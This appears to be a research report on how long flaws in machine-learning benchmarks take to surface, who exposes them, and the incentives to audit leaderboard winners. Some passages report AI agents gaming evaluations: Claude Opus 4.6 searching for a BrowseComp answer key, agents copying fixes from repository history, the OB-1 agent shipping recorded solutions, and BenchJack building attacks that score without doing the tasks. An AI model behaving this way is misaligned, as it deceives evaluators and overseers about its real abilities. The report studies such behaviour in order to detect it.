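For a flaw in the benchmark itself, the discovery delay is $E-R$. If an entrant introduces the flaw, for instance by hiding answers in the code, the delay is $E-W$, because the flaw didn't exist before the entry.

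$E-W$ can be negative, because the evidence can come before the winner. The evidence about VQA was public by November 2015, at least six months before VQA's first challenge closed on 5 June 2016.

Whether a flaw is publicly known also matters. When Sturm submitted his study of GTZAN, critics replied that researchers already agreed the dataset should be discarded. He found no paper that mentioned such an agreement, so even if it existed, it would not have helped a newcomer choose a dataset.

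### Sixteen cases

The table lists delays from longest to shortest. A delay is approximate where the table gives only a year, and a dash means there is no clear date.

| Case | Release | Winning result | First public evidence | Correction or withdrawal | Discovery delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTZAN | 2002 | – | Nov 2012 | Jun 2013 | 10 years |
| PASCAL VOC tag | Jun 2007 | 2011 | Dec 2015 | – | 8.5 years |
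| SNLI | 2015 | – | 2018 | 2018 | about 3 years |
| Argument comprehension | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 | about 2 years |
| SWE-bench repository history | 2023 | – | mid-2025 | by Jun 2026 | about 2 years |
| FB15k | Dec 2013 | – | Jul 2015 | Jul 2015 | 19 months |
| EEG object classes | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | about 1 year |
| Story Cloze | 2016 | Feb 2017 | Feb 2017 | – | about 1 year |
| PetFinder | – | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 9 months from the win |
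| SWE-Bench Pro | 2025 | – | May 2026 | Jul 2026 | under 1 year |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 | – | under 1 year |
| ChestX-ray14 | 2017 | Nov 2017 | Dec 2017 | – | under 1 year |
| Chatbot Arena | 2023 | Apr 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | under 9 months from the win |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | – | 2024 | Feb 2026 | under 5 months |
| VQA | Oct 2015 | Jun 2016 | by Nov 2015 | Apr 2017 | 1 month at most |
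| OB-1 | 2025 | Mar 2026 | Mar 2026 | 2026 | 6 days at most |

The median delay is a little under a year, and delays range from a few days to ten years. The mean is roughly two years, but GTZAN and PASCAL VOC account for more than half of the total delay.

Several of these dates depend on what one accepts as evidence. For GTZAN, the table uses the date of Sturm's workshop paper, *An Analysis of the GTZAN Music Genre Dataset*, which first catalogued the faults. Sturm later found earlier remarks about them. In 2005 two researchers noticed that files with neighbouring numbers tended to sound alike. In 2010 another inferred that some artists appeared many times, and in 2011 a master's student reported seven duplicates. The delay is three, eight or nine years if one of these remarks counts as the discovery, and ten if only the workshop paper does.

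VQA's makers published the first evidence themselves. Agrawal and colleagues report that their best model scored 58% with images and 50% without them, while people answering without the images scored only 41%. They took the human result as proof that the images were essential. Comparing the model and the people without images is more informative, because a model can beat people at answering questions about unseen pictures only if it has learned patterns in the dataset. They first posted the paper in May 2015 and later revised it, so the table uses the more cautious date of November 2015, when *Yin and Yang* (2015) analysed the same weakness in the benchmark's cartoon scenes, using a program that memorised the most common answer to questions starting with the same four words.

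Different flaws in the same benchmark can also take different amounts of time to find. Aleithan and colleagues found solutions in the task descriptions of SWE-bench Verified within months of its release. OpenAI audited the benchmark's faulty tests a year and a half after the release.

The correction dates are a poor guide to when people stopped using the flawed version. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced FB15k, and Toutanova and Chen supplied a repaired version along with their warning, so $C-E$ is zero. But Dettmers and colleagues noted in 2017 that researchers were still using the old version. In 2020, *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* still argued against the originals, reporting that 4,658 of the 5,000 test facts in WN18 had their reverse in the training data.

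A correction can also be incomplete. The full balanced version of VQA came out in April 2017, about a year and a half after the evidence appeared. In 2019, *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* reported that models still relied on the wording of the questions.

### Why the table cannot give a true average

The table contains only flaws that somebody has found. Suppose ten benchmarks come out on the same day, each with one flaw, and people find the first flaw after one year, the second after two, and so on up to ten. The true average delay is 5.5 years, but a table drawn up after four years would include only the first four flaws, whose average delay is 2.5 years.

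Now suppose a second batch of ten, with the same delays, comes out six years after the first. When the first batch is ten years old, the second is four.

| | Flaws found so far | Average delay of those found | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, 10 years old | 10 of 10 | 5.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Second batch, 4 years old | 4 of 10 | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |

Discovery appears to have become more than twice as fast, although its actual speed has not changed. Flaws that nobody ever finds make the table more misleading, because they never enter it.

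Recent benchmarks in the real table have the same problem. SWE-Bench Pro came out in 2025, so a flaw in it that will take five years to find can't be in a table drawn up in 2026.

The table also over-represents famous cases, and it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the average delay. More people examine a famous benchmark, which should shorten the delay. But people also like to retell stories about flaws that went unnoticed for a decade, while a flaw fixed in the first week may never be written up.

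A better measure would be the share of flawed benchmarks whose flaw became public within a fixed period after release, such as two years, counting only benchmarks at least that old. This would give old and new benchmarks the same amount of time for their flaws to be found. But it requires knowing how many benchmarks are flawed, including those whose flaws are still unknown, so someone would have to choose benchmarks without regard to their reputation and audit all of them.

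### Leakage across the sciences

Reviews of published research come closer to such a sample. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly, to include test data that do not represent the population a paper makes claims about, so their definition covers the hospital differences that Zech and colleagues found.

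They call the total a lower bound because fields use different words for the same error, which made a systematic search impossible. Most reviewers had also read only the papers, so they would have missed any errors hidden in the code.

The two researchers keep a list on a project website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The May 2024 update lists 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Twenty of the reviews also state how many papers were examined. In total, their reviewers checked 1,014 papers and found problems in 560, or 55%. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share is 48%. Reviewers may have chosen areas where they expected trouble, so this isn't an estimate for science as a whole. An affected paper's conclusion may also be right. Still, people who check whole groups of papers often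 find leakage in about half of them, which suggests that many flaws in benchmark results are also undiscovered and that the median of just under a year is too low.

The list can't be used to calculate a better median, because it gives the year of each review but not the dates of the papers the reviewers faulted. It also leaves out modelling contests and research on machine learning methods, which account for most of the sixteen cases. One reason Kapoor and Narayanan treat contests separately is that an impartial organiser keeps the answers from the entrants, though an entrant in the PetFinder contest obtained them anyway.

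*Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post on the AI Snake Oil blog, gives one dated case. *Nature* published a cancer study in 2020, and critics found leakage in it in 2023. By then, other papers had cited the study more than 600 times.

The distribution of fields shows the effect of missing cases. Most of the 30 fields are medical. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the researchers strongly suspect this is because medicine puts more effort into checking published work, since mistakes there can do more harm. A field may have no entries only because nobody reviewed its work.

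### Possible reasons for the delays

A lack of suitable tests may not explain the delay in the PASCAL VOC case. The method that exposed the tag appeared in a journal in July 2015, only five months before the finding, but Lapuschkin and colleagues cite methods from 2012 for visualising what similar classifiers relied on, and one can find a tag by looking at photographs. The training data contained 287 pictures with horses (Everingham and Winn, 2007, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*). If a fifth of them carried the tag, someone who looked at 20 at random had only about a 1% chance of seeing no tag ($0.8^{20}\approx 0.01$), though someone who saw one might not have realised that a classifier could use it. Samek and Müller assume that nobody had checked the pictures systematically, and add that a person who did could easily have missed the problem.

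Tests also existed for the other benchmarks. The makers of Freebase, the database behind FB15k, had explicitly recorded which relations were the reverse of each other. But people were slow to apply a test from one task to another. The VQA team ran its question-only models in 2015, but no one published the equivalent test for SNLI until 2018, or for argument comprehension until 2019.

The effort needed to check a result explains the delay even less. Listening to all 1,000 half-minute excerpts in GTZAN takes eight hours and twenty minutes, but nobody catalogued the faults for ten years. Testing the EEG result required new recordings of a volunteer's brain, and the delay was about a year. Easy checks don't always work, either. In 2006 one team listened to some of GTZAN and reported its impression that "no artist appears twice". Sturm later established that all 100 blues excerpts come from nine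 artists, and that more than a third of the reggae is by Bob Marley.

Public data did not ensure quick discovery. The data were open to everyone in the two slowest cases, whereas few people could read the winning PetFinder code, and its flaw came out in nine months. But when data or code are secret, outsiders may never find the flaw, and the case will be missing from the table. The table therefore can't show that secrecy does little harm.

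The cases better fit the explanation that flaws are found sooner when a result looks too good. The PASCAL VOC classifier had an ordinary score for its type. Scores on GTZAN rose over several years, as they would in a healthy field, and more than half of the 100 papers that used it appeared in 2010–2012, just before the catalogue. By contrast, BERT's high score on argument comprehension made Niven and Kao suspicious, and they exposed the cue in the same paper that reported the score. Kapoor and Narayanan also began their work on leakage after reading that models could predict civil wars with well over 90% accuracy.

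PetFinder is the exception. Its winning score stood for nine months even though, if Vice's figures are right, it was about twice what the entry would have earned honestly. A startling score helps expose a flaw only when somebody is inclined to doubt it. AI Snake Oil describes researchers' habit of looking for mistakes when a model does badly but believing the result when it does well.

In some cases, models had not yet learned to exploit the flaw. If the SWE-bench maintainers are right that only recent models read the repository's future commits, there was no misbehaviour to notice for much of the two years. The argument comprehension benchmark looked sound in 2017 partly because the language model its makers tried could not pick up the cue. For PASCAL VOC, the delay was about five years rather than eight and a half if counted from 2010, when classifiers using improved Fisher vectors arrived.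 This explanation doesn't work for GTZAN, which contains 50 exact repetitions that some of the oldest methods in the field could have exploited from the start.

### Whether delays have become shorter

The table's three benchmarks from before 2015 have a median delay of 8.5 years. For the thirteen later cases, the median is under a year and the longest delay is about three years. Part of this difference is certainly illusory, as in the invented example, because nobody can yet have observed a five-year delay on a benchmark from 2023.

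That can't explain why the table has no long delays among the cases from 2015 to 2017, since at least nine years have passed. But people stop examining a benchmark when they stop using it. GTZAN's faults came to light after ten years because it was more popular than ever. Few researchers have a reason to audit a 2015 benchmark that current models have mastered, so its remaining flaws may never be found. There are also only three early cases, so one more quick discovery from that period would change the comparison considerably.

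Certain checks have become much faster, which is a better reason than the table to think that some delays really have shortened. Monk Z used an AI agent to inspect OB-1, and Cursor had one read 731 transcripts. Such agents help find flaws that leave a readable trace, such as an answer file or a copied fix. They help less when a model has memorised the answers or relies on a subtle cue in the data, and the sixteen cases provide no good evidence that those flaws are being found any faster.

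## Who found the flaws

The people who made a benchmark or hold its top score have the most to lose from a flaw, so one might expect outsiders to find most flaws. As a rough test, the next table sorts the sixteen cases in the delay table by how the people who first published evidence of the flaw were connected to the benchmark and its winner at the time. Five cases have two labels, either because one finder fits both or because different people shared the discovery.

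| Finder's relation to the benchmark or winner | Cases | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Made the benchmark | VQA, SNLI | 2 |
| Held the winning result | Story Cloze, argument comprehension | 2 |
| Competed with the winner or the benchmark | PetFinder, Chatbot Arena, SWE-Bench Pro, OB-1 | 4 |
| Other researchers in the same field | GTZAN, PASCAL VOC, SNLI, Story Cloze, FB15k, EEG, COVID-19 X-rays, SWE-bench Verified | 8 |
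| Specialist from another field | ChestX-ray14 | 1 |
| Student | PetFinder | 1 |
| Independent individual | SWE-bench repository history | 1 |
| Laboratory or institute that uses the benchmark | SWE-bench repository history, SWE-Bench Pro | 2 |
| Government institute | none | 0 |

Some of these labels are debatable. The team that examined Chatbot Arena counts as a competitor because it included Cohere staff, and Cohere's models are ranked there. The person who first reported the leak in SWE-bench's repository history counts as independent, but may have worked for a company or a university. The table probably undercounts students, because papers rarely say which of their authors are students. At least one student not counted in the table found a flaw on the list, in a course project on SNLI that Poliak and colleagues credit.

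In twelve of the sixteen cases, no maker or winner was among the finders, which supports the common belief that outsiders find these flaws. But nearly all of these outsiders worked in the same field. The only exceptions were the radiologist who examined ChestX-ray14 and possibly the person who reported the SWE-bench leak.

Sixteen cases are too few to establish what share of flaws outsiders find. Even in a random sample, twelve out of sixteen would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 48% to 93%, and this sample isn't random. Makers who find a flaw before release can fix it, and winners who find one can keep quiet, so neither discovery would appear in the table. Outsiders are also far more numerous. Two people introduced GTZAN, for example, and at least 100 published works had used it. Four cases out of sixteen is a lot for so few makers and winners.

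### Makers and winners who exposed their own work

Samuel Bowman, who led the creation of SNLI, co-wrote one of the papers that exposed its cue. Some of VQA's creators also exposed its weakness and helped rebalance it.

The makers of Story Cloze took longer to accept that it had a flaw. *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* (Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest that the University of Washington team won with 75.2%, ahead of seven other teams. The team's classifier that ignored the stories would have come third on its own. The organisers, who included three of the benchmark's makers, called this classifier's score remarkably good, but left open whether it had picked up an artifact of the test or something general about how stories end. They had some reason for caution, since all the entries had used the same published test set. But the winners had already traced the cue to how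 crowd workers wrote the wrong endings, and another team had independently scored 72.5% from the endings alone.

A year later, two of the organisers helped settle the question. In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) changed the instructions to crowd workers and collected new endings with less of the bias. The model that had led on the old test performed worse on the new one.

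Niven and Kao exposed the cue behind their own best result, and their experience as contestants probably helped. They had entered the 2018 contest on the same benchmark with the system described in *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018). Only one system in that contest had scored above 60%, so they knew that BERT's 77% was surprising, while a newcomer might have taken it as one more success for the model. They had also already tried leaving the claim out of the question.

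Companies sometimes report such behaviour in their own models too. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), Anthropic found in March that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find information on the web, and searched for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. It could see this because it had the full record of the runs, which a reader of the final score would not have.

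### The winners of KDD Cup 2008

In April 2008, *KDD Cup 2008 and the Workshop on Mining Medical Data* (Krishnapuram, 2008) invited entries for that year's KDD Cup, a yearly data mining contest. The task was to detect breast cancer in X-ray images, with data from Siemens Medical Solutions. The case isn't among the sixteen above, but it shows particularly well how a winner can find a flaw.

In *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008), Perlich, Melville and colleagues explain how they won both tasks in a competition. The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Siemens software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots on the patients' images and described each spot with 117 unexplained numbers. In the first task, entrants ranked the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. In the second, they listed as many healthy patients as they could, and a single patient with cancer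 on the list disqualified the entry.

Each patient also had an identification number, which should be unrelated to her health. When the team compared these numbers with the diagnoses, the patients fell into four groups.

| Identification number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

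The team guessed that the organisers had combined data from different institutions. The organisers later explained that they had added patients from other time periods to get more cancer cases.

The team used the leak, which was essential in the second task. Without the identification numbers, their models typically placed a patient with cancer among the first 200 or so on the healthy list. With the numbers, the first such mistake came at around the 1,100th patient. They submitted a list of 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin.

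In the first task, where the highest possible score was 0.1, the numbers raised a simple model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882 on data the team had set aside. In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) report final scores of 0.0933 for the team and 0.089 for the runner-up. The gain from the leak was about as large as the winning margin, so it may have decided first place here too, although gains from different improvements don't always add up.

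Perlich and colleagues then checked whether deleting the identification numbers would have fixed the contest. They trained a model to predict each patient's group using only the 117 numbers for harmless spots. Without the cancerous spots, the model couldn't identify a group by its higher cancer rate. It recognised the first group with an AUC of 0.865 and the last with 0.75. The images themselves therefore carried traces of where or when they were taken, and the team concluded that every entrant had probably benefited without knowing it. Zech and colleagues used much the same reasoning ten years later, when they trained a network to recognise hospitals.

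Every entrant received the identification numbers, so the winners had no special access. They were in the habit of examining data without deciding beforehand what mattered, which they called "something of a lost art" in their field. The team also had experience, because one member, Saharon Rosset, had co-written winners' reports on the KDD Cups of 2000 and 2007, two contests that had leaks.

The same team won another medical contest in 2008, run by the professional society INFORMS, and found a leak there too. Entrants had to detect which hospital records had originally contained a diagnosis of pneumonia. The organisers had deleted the diagnosis codes, but the gaps left a recognisable pattern. Rosset and colleagues estimate that a model using only this pattern would have scored an AUC of 0.84, compared with the runner-up's 0.83. Their own entry scored 0.88 with or without the feature they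 had built from the leak, apparently because their software for combining the tables had picked up the pattern automatically. A team using that software could therefore have won without noticing the leak.

Other people have also found more than one flaw. Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith worked on the Story Cloze study and then on the SNLI study a year later, and Siskind took part in three critiques of EEG experiments. Ideas seem to have spread more slowly between groups that didn't share members. In 2018, for example, Poliak and colleagues suggested applying their method to visual question answering (VQA) in the future, but VQA's makers had already tried it.

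### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

The ImageNet organisers kept the answers to the test images secret. Teams uploaded their predictions to a server that returned a score. The rules limited each team to two submissions a week to keep teams from tuning their systems to the test set.

By 2015 companies were competing over fractions of a percentage point. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) gives error rates of 4.94% for Microsoft on 6 February and 4.8% for Google five days later. On 11 May Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported 4.58%, down from 5.98%.

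The organisers noticed irregularities on 14 May. In a public notice on 19 May, ImageNet (2015) said the matter had been "brought to our attention", so the organisers may have had a tip. According to ImageNet's second notice, on 2 June, a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November and 13 May, including more than 40 in five days in March. The submission limit allowed about 48 over the whole period. The organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months.

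Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for a mistake but denied cheating. He read the limit as two submissions per person, which by his count allowed a team of five about 260. That reading would allow the total of 200 submissions, but not the 40 made in five days, when five people could have made only ten. It also doesn't explain why the team needed 30 accounts. Baidu investigated, concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him.

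The extra submissions probably gained Baidu little by luck alone. With 100,000 test images and an error rate of 4.58%, the standard deviation due to chance is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.0458\times0.9542}{100{,}000}}\approx0.07\text{ percentage points}.$$

If all submissions were equally good, choosing the best of 200 would lower the reported error by about 0.18 points through luck, and choosing the best of the permitted 48 would lower it by about 0.15. Exceeding the limit therefore added only about 0.03 points to the effect of luck, while Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22. The effect is smaller for real submissions because they resemble each other. But the organisers pointed out that a team can also use test scores to decide what to develop next, and this calculation doesn't include that advantage.

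The server's records could help to measure how much the breach had helped the team. In *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence suggested analysing them to test Wu's explanation. The organisers published how many submissions the team had made and when, but said that they had to stay neutral and could not work with any team to interpret the results. Outsiders had to trust the organisers' account of the breach and could not work out its effect.

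The organisers also had the evidence long before they acted on it. They had been receiving submissions from the 30 accounts for more than five months when the investigation began, three days after Baidu announced a record.

A top score also prompted the organisers of Terminal-Bench to look closely. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the agent OB-1 seemed to qualify for first place in September 2025. Within about a week, the organisers noticed that it had set a 30-minute limit for every task, when most tasks allowed five minutes, which gave it extra time on 75 of the 80 tasks. They accepted that the company had acted in good faith, and OB-1 returned to first place after it ran again with the right limits. Six months later, the maker of a rival agent exposed the recorded solutions inside OB-1's software. Terminal-Bench acknowledges that it relies partly on the community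 to detect cheating after the fact.

### Competitors as finders

People with competing products found four of the sixteen flaws, three of them since 2025. They know the tasks, have the equipment to run them, and have a reason to doubt a score that beats their own. But they choose which flaws to look for and publicise, so it matters whether others can check their evidence.

Monk Z had an obvious interest in removing a competitor from first place. But he quoted OB-1's software at length, and the package was still in a public archive, so readers could check for themselves. The organisers confirmed the finding and OpenBlock apologised, so there is little reason to worry about his motive.

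Datacurve's findings are harder to assess. VentureBeat reports that the company described the leak in SWE-Bench Pro as part of its analysis for DeepSWE, its own competing benchmark. Datacurve then gained directly when the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices, a change reported in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

Others have confirmed the leak. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, explains how agents could read the repository's history and how the center hid that history in its own tests. The center seems to have done this before Datacurve published, in which case Datacurve was not the first to find the leak.

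Datacurve's rates are less certain than the leak itself. Some accounts say Claude Opus took the fix from the history in 18% to 25% of its passes. AI Engineer (2026), describing a talk about DeepSWE, instead says these figures are rates of attempts to use the history, and notes that the talk gave no exact denominators. The difference matters because Opus 4.6 has the higher figure, yet its score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by less than a point when Cursor blocked both the history and most of the web. If both findings are right, Opus 4.6 often looked for the fix but rarely needed it, though the two companies may have run the model differently.

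Cursor promotes benchmarks built from private code, but Jain published scores under both harnesses and described the restrictions, so another team with access to the models could repeat the comparison. The finding that 63% of successes involved a retrieved fix is harder to check because it depends on how Cursor's auditing agent judged 731 transcripts, and the article shows only short examples from them. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Zheng and colleagues later ran controlled experiments on the same benchmark and identified four ways agents got around its restrictions. Their results support Cursor's general claim, but not the 63% figure.

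OpenAI both uses coding benchmarks and competes on them. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark made by Scale AI, came out in the same week as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. A model developer might gain from discrediting a test on which its competitors do well. But OpenAI had already abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which it had created itself, and retracting its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro meant admitting a mistake. The more serious problem is that OpenAI didn't name the broken tasks, so Scale AI can't check them.

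Competitors also seem to examine each other's work more closely than their own, as Datacurve's retraction of its DeepSWE scores suggests. Scale AI, too, has both found flaws in others' work and had flaws found in its own. NIST, the US standards institute, credits it with catching models that looked up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of those benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

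### AI systems as reviewers

Evaluation organisations that don't sell models have a different advantage, because they keep transcripts from many companies' models. CAISI, which is part of NIST, searched its own transcripts with an AI tool. Hamin and Edelman report that at least 4.8% of the runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench succeeded by cheating, a much higher rate than the tool found on Cybench or SWE-bench Verified. No government institute was the first to find the flaw in any of the sixteen cases, but few outsiders could have found these runs, since the transcripts belonged to CAISI.

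AI reviewers can also look for weaknesses before any model has exploited them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, which examines the design of a benchmark for agents and tries to build an attack that earns a high score without doing the tasks. On ten popular benchmarks, it found 219 flaws and produced ten working attacks. It can propose repairs and test them again. The results show that a model could use such attacks, but not that any benchmark winner did. The paper also cites earlier work in which detection of reward hacking was far from reliable, even under controlled conditions.

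Some cheating becomes visible only when a reviewer compares many transcripts. A single run that begins by reading a file of instructions may look normal, but dozens of runs that begin with correct, task-specific instructions suggest that someone has supplied the answers. Meerkat, the system that exposed several top entries on Terminal-Bench, was built for this. According to DebugML, it groups similar transcripts and then has an AI agent investigate the promising groups. It doesn't need examples of the cheating, but a person has to describe in ordinary language what counts as a violation.

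People also decide where these systems look. Monk Z had his agent examine his competitors' submissions, Cursor chose a public benchmark to compare with its private one, and CAISI searched its own records. Reading a thousand transcripts is much less work with an AI reviewer, but this only helps people who have the transcripts and want to know what is in them.

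## The incentives for and against auditing a winner

Anyone who has the transcripts, code or data behind a winning score still needs a reason to spend time checking them. Most of the people who would benefit from an audit would not be doing the work, and the team that could do it most easily may prefer not to know the result.

### Who gains and who loses

The winning team has the code and remembers what it tried, so it can usually audit the result with less work than any outsider. It also has the most to lose. A top score can bring a publication, customers or job offers, and a team that finds a flaw in private has to choose between giving these up and keeping quiet. Reporting the flaw can still benefit the team. Niven and Kao, for example, scored 77% on an argument comprehension test with BERT and published a paper explaining why the score shouldn't be trusted.

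Investors want to know whether a company's leading score is sound before they buy a stake in it. They have less reason to audit the score afterward, when the audit can only confirm what they paid for or make it worth less. Customers benefit from an accurate score at any time, but a company choosing between two coding models can try both on its own work. That is more useful to the company than finding out why a public ranking is wrong, and it probably costs less.

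Rivals gain directly when a top-ranked system loses its place, which is why they found several of the recent flaws. A flaw in a benchmark may drive users away, as when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its indices, but the benchmark's owners can also publish a repaired version as a new benchmark with a new paper. VQA's makers did this when they balanced their photographs.

Reviewers, who decide which papers a conference accepts, have little reason to look for flaws. Many volunteer, and others have to review because they submitted papers. In *Position*, a paper on how machine learning conferences deal with errors, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) know of only two incentives to review well: the best reviewers get free registration, and organisers can reject the papers of people who review badly, though they seldom do. Reviewers also have only a few weeks, and proving a deep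 flaw usually takes longer.

Organisers punish reviewers when a violation is easy to prove. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML, one of the largest conferences, rejected 497 papers that year, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using language models. It would be much harder to prove that a reviewer should have noticed a telltale word in a dataset.

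Once a conference has accepted a paper, its organisers can do little about a flaw. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest conferences have no editorial board that could remove a paper and no procedure for attaching a correction, and they leave withdrawal to the people who wrote the paper. Organisers may also have praised the work, as when ICML gave a 2022 Outstanding Paper award to a method for training models without exposing private data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues then argued that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline.

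### An illustration with invented numbers

Let $c$ be the cost of an audit, $p$ the chance that it finds a flaw, and $b$ what the auditor gains from publishing the flaw, after subtracting the trouble of any dispute. The auditor can expect to end up with

$$pb-c.$$

Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw. Suppose also that 500 teams rely on the score, and that each would avoid $2,000 of wasted work if the flaw became known.

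| Who pays for the audit | Gain if it finds a flaw | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| An academic with no stake | $30,000 | −$14,000 |
| One of the 500 teams | $2,000 | −$19,600 |
| A rival of the winner | $300,000 | +$40,000 |
| All 500 teams together | $1,000,000 | +$180,000 |

An audit would save the 500 teams together an average of ten dollars for every dollar spent, but no team would pay for one alone. The academic wouldn't either, because only one audit in five finds a flaw, and the reward for finding it doesn't cover the cost of all five. Even if half of all audits found a flaw, roughly the share in the leakage reviews that Kapoor and Narayanan collected, the academic would lose an average of $5,000 per audit. At the original 20%, the academic would make money only if the cost fell below $6,000 or the reward rose above $100,000.

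The calculation is different for the winner, because somebody else may find the flaw anyway. Suppose the team can check its own work for $5,000 and would be sure to find a flaw if there is one. Reporting it would cost the team $100,000, while being exposed by an outsider would cost $300,000. With a 20% chance of a flaw, checking and reporting costs $25,000 on average ($5,000 + 0.2 × $100,000). If $q$ is the chance that outsiders discover an existing flaw, not checking costs

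$$0.2\times q\times \$300{,}000=\$60{,}000\,q.$$

A winner does better by not checking its own work unless $q$ is above about 42%. Frequent outside audits could therefore lead winners to check their own work, including winners that no outsider ever audits. The table doesn't include this benefit.

### Arguments and interviews about what the field rewards

Few studies have measured these incentives directly, and much of the best-known writing on them is argument. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised habits in the field's papers. They wrote it to start a discussion at a workshop, said they did not offer a balanced view, and admitted to the same habits themselves.

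Lipton and Steinhardt preferred to criticise established researchers, because being singled out might have consequences for junior students, who could not reply on equal terms. Considerate critics may therefore leave some flawed work alone. But Lipton and Steinhardt don't seem to have felt much at risk themselves, since they said their community gave them enough freedom to criticise it.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) uses case studies to argue that social and political pressures influence which benchmarks become standard. The research community chooses them partly through peer-review norms and where it invests resources. If that is right, someone who finds a flaw in a standard benchmark also questions results that many reviewers have accepted, and perhaps some of their own.

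Interviews provide more systematic evidence about work on data, where many cues originate. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa, and the United States who used AI in fields such as health and conservation. They concluded that data is the "most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI". They also looked for what they call data cascades, in which a problem with the data causes further problems later, and found that these had a prevalence of 92% and were often avoidable.

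The 92% measures how common such trouble was among the people interviewed, not what a researcher gives up by auditing a benchmark instead of building a new model. Practitioners who deploy systems in clinics may also face different pressures from people competing on a leaderboard. The study does support one part of the explanation for late discovery, that people put off examining data because they get little credit for it.

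### What critics say it cost them

Schaeffer and colleagues collected stories from researchers who had criticised published work. They say they rely on anecdotes because peer-reviewed evidence on the subject is scarce, and they accept that most of the stories probably have another side. Several are about their own criticisms, and they use the collection to argue for a reform, so they had reason to choose stories that support it.

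One researcher found that a new training method had looked better than the usual one only because its developers had tuned the usual one badly. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, saying that the research community would not value one. Anyone who searches only published papers will miss his finding, although it is the same kind of flaw that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found in recommender systems.

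Another critic, Andreas Kirsch, chose the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) because it invites reproducibility studies. He still had to push back hard against reviewers who weren't interested in the work he was criticising. Reviewers may also have worked on the criticised paper, or with the people who did. Schaeffer and colleagues consider such ties less common than indifference, but they can lead to strong opposition.

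Schaeffer himself used the public comments at ICLR, another large conference, to accuse a 2025 submission of deliberately suppressing contrary evidence. The organiser in charge of the paper's reviews rejected it, but the conference overruled the decision and selected the paper for a spotlight. A critic can therefore convince the person closest to the decision and still fail. Schaeffer may nonetheless have been wrong, since whoever overruled the rejection may have had good reasons.

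Critics also risk embarrassment if they are wrong. One team reported that the defence against manipulated images in "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was not robust, but later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Even a sound criticism can start a quarrel, as Li and colleagues' critique of the EEG experiments did.

Some published claims are too vague to refute, which makes a critic's work harder. Carlini complained that InstaHide, a privacy method, never defined "private", so nobody could prove that it had failed. A benchmark score is more specific, but the ability it is supposed to measure is often loosely defined. If a system turns out to rely on a cue instead of that ability, its developers can reply that they never claimed more than the score.

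### Critics who did well

Reviewers don't always object to criticism. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent publications on deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the methods were not the improvements people had thought they were. Their paper appeared at a leading conference and won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues mention it while arguing that such papers are harder to publish, which may well be true.

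Citations are a common measure of academic reward, and the evidence on whether critiques earn them is mixed. In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. By 2025 the critique had 2% as many citations as the original. Because people tend to critique papers that are already famous, 2% of the original's citations can still be a respectable number. A fairer comparison would be with other papers the same researchers could have written in the same time.

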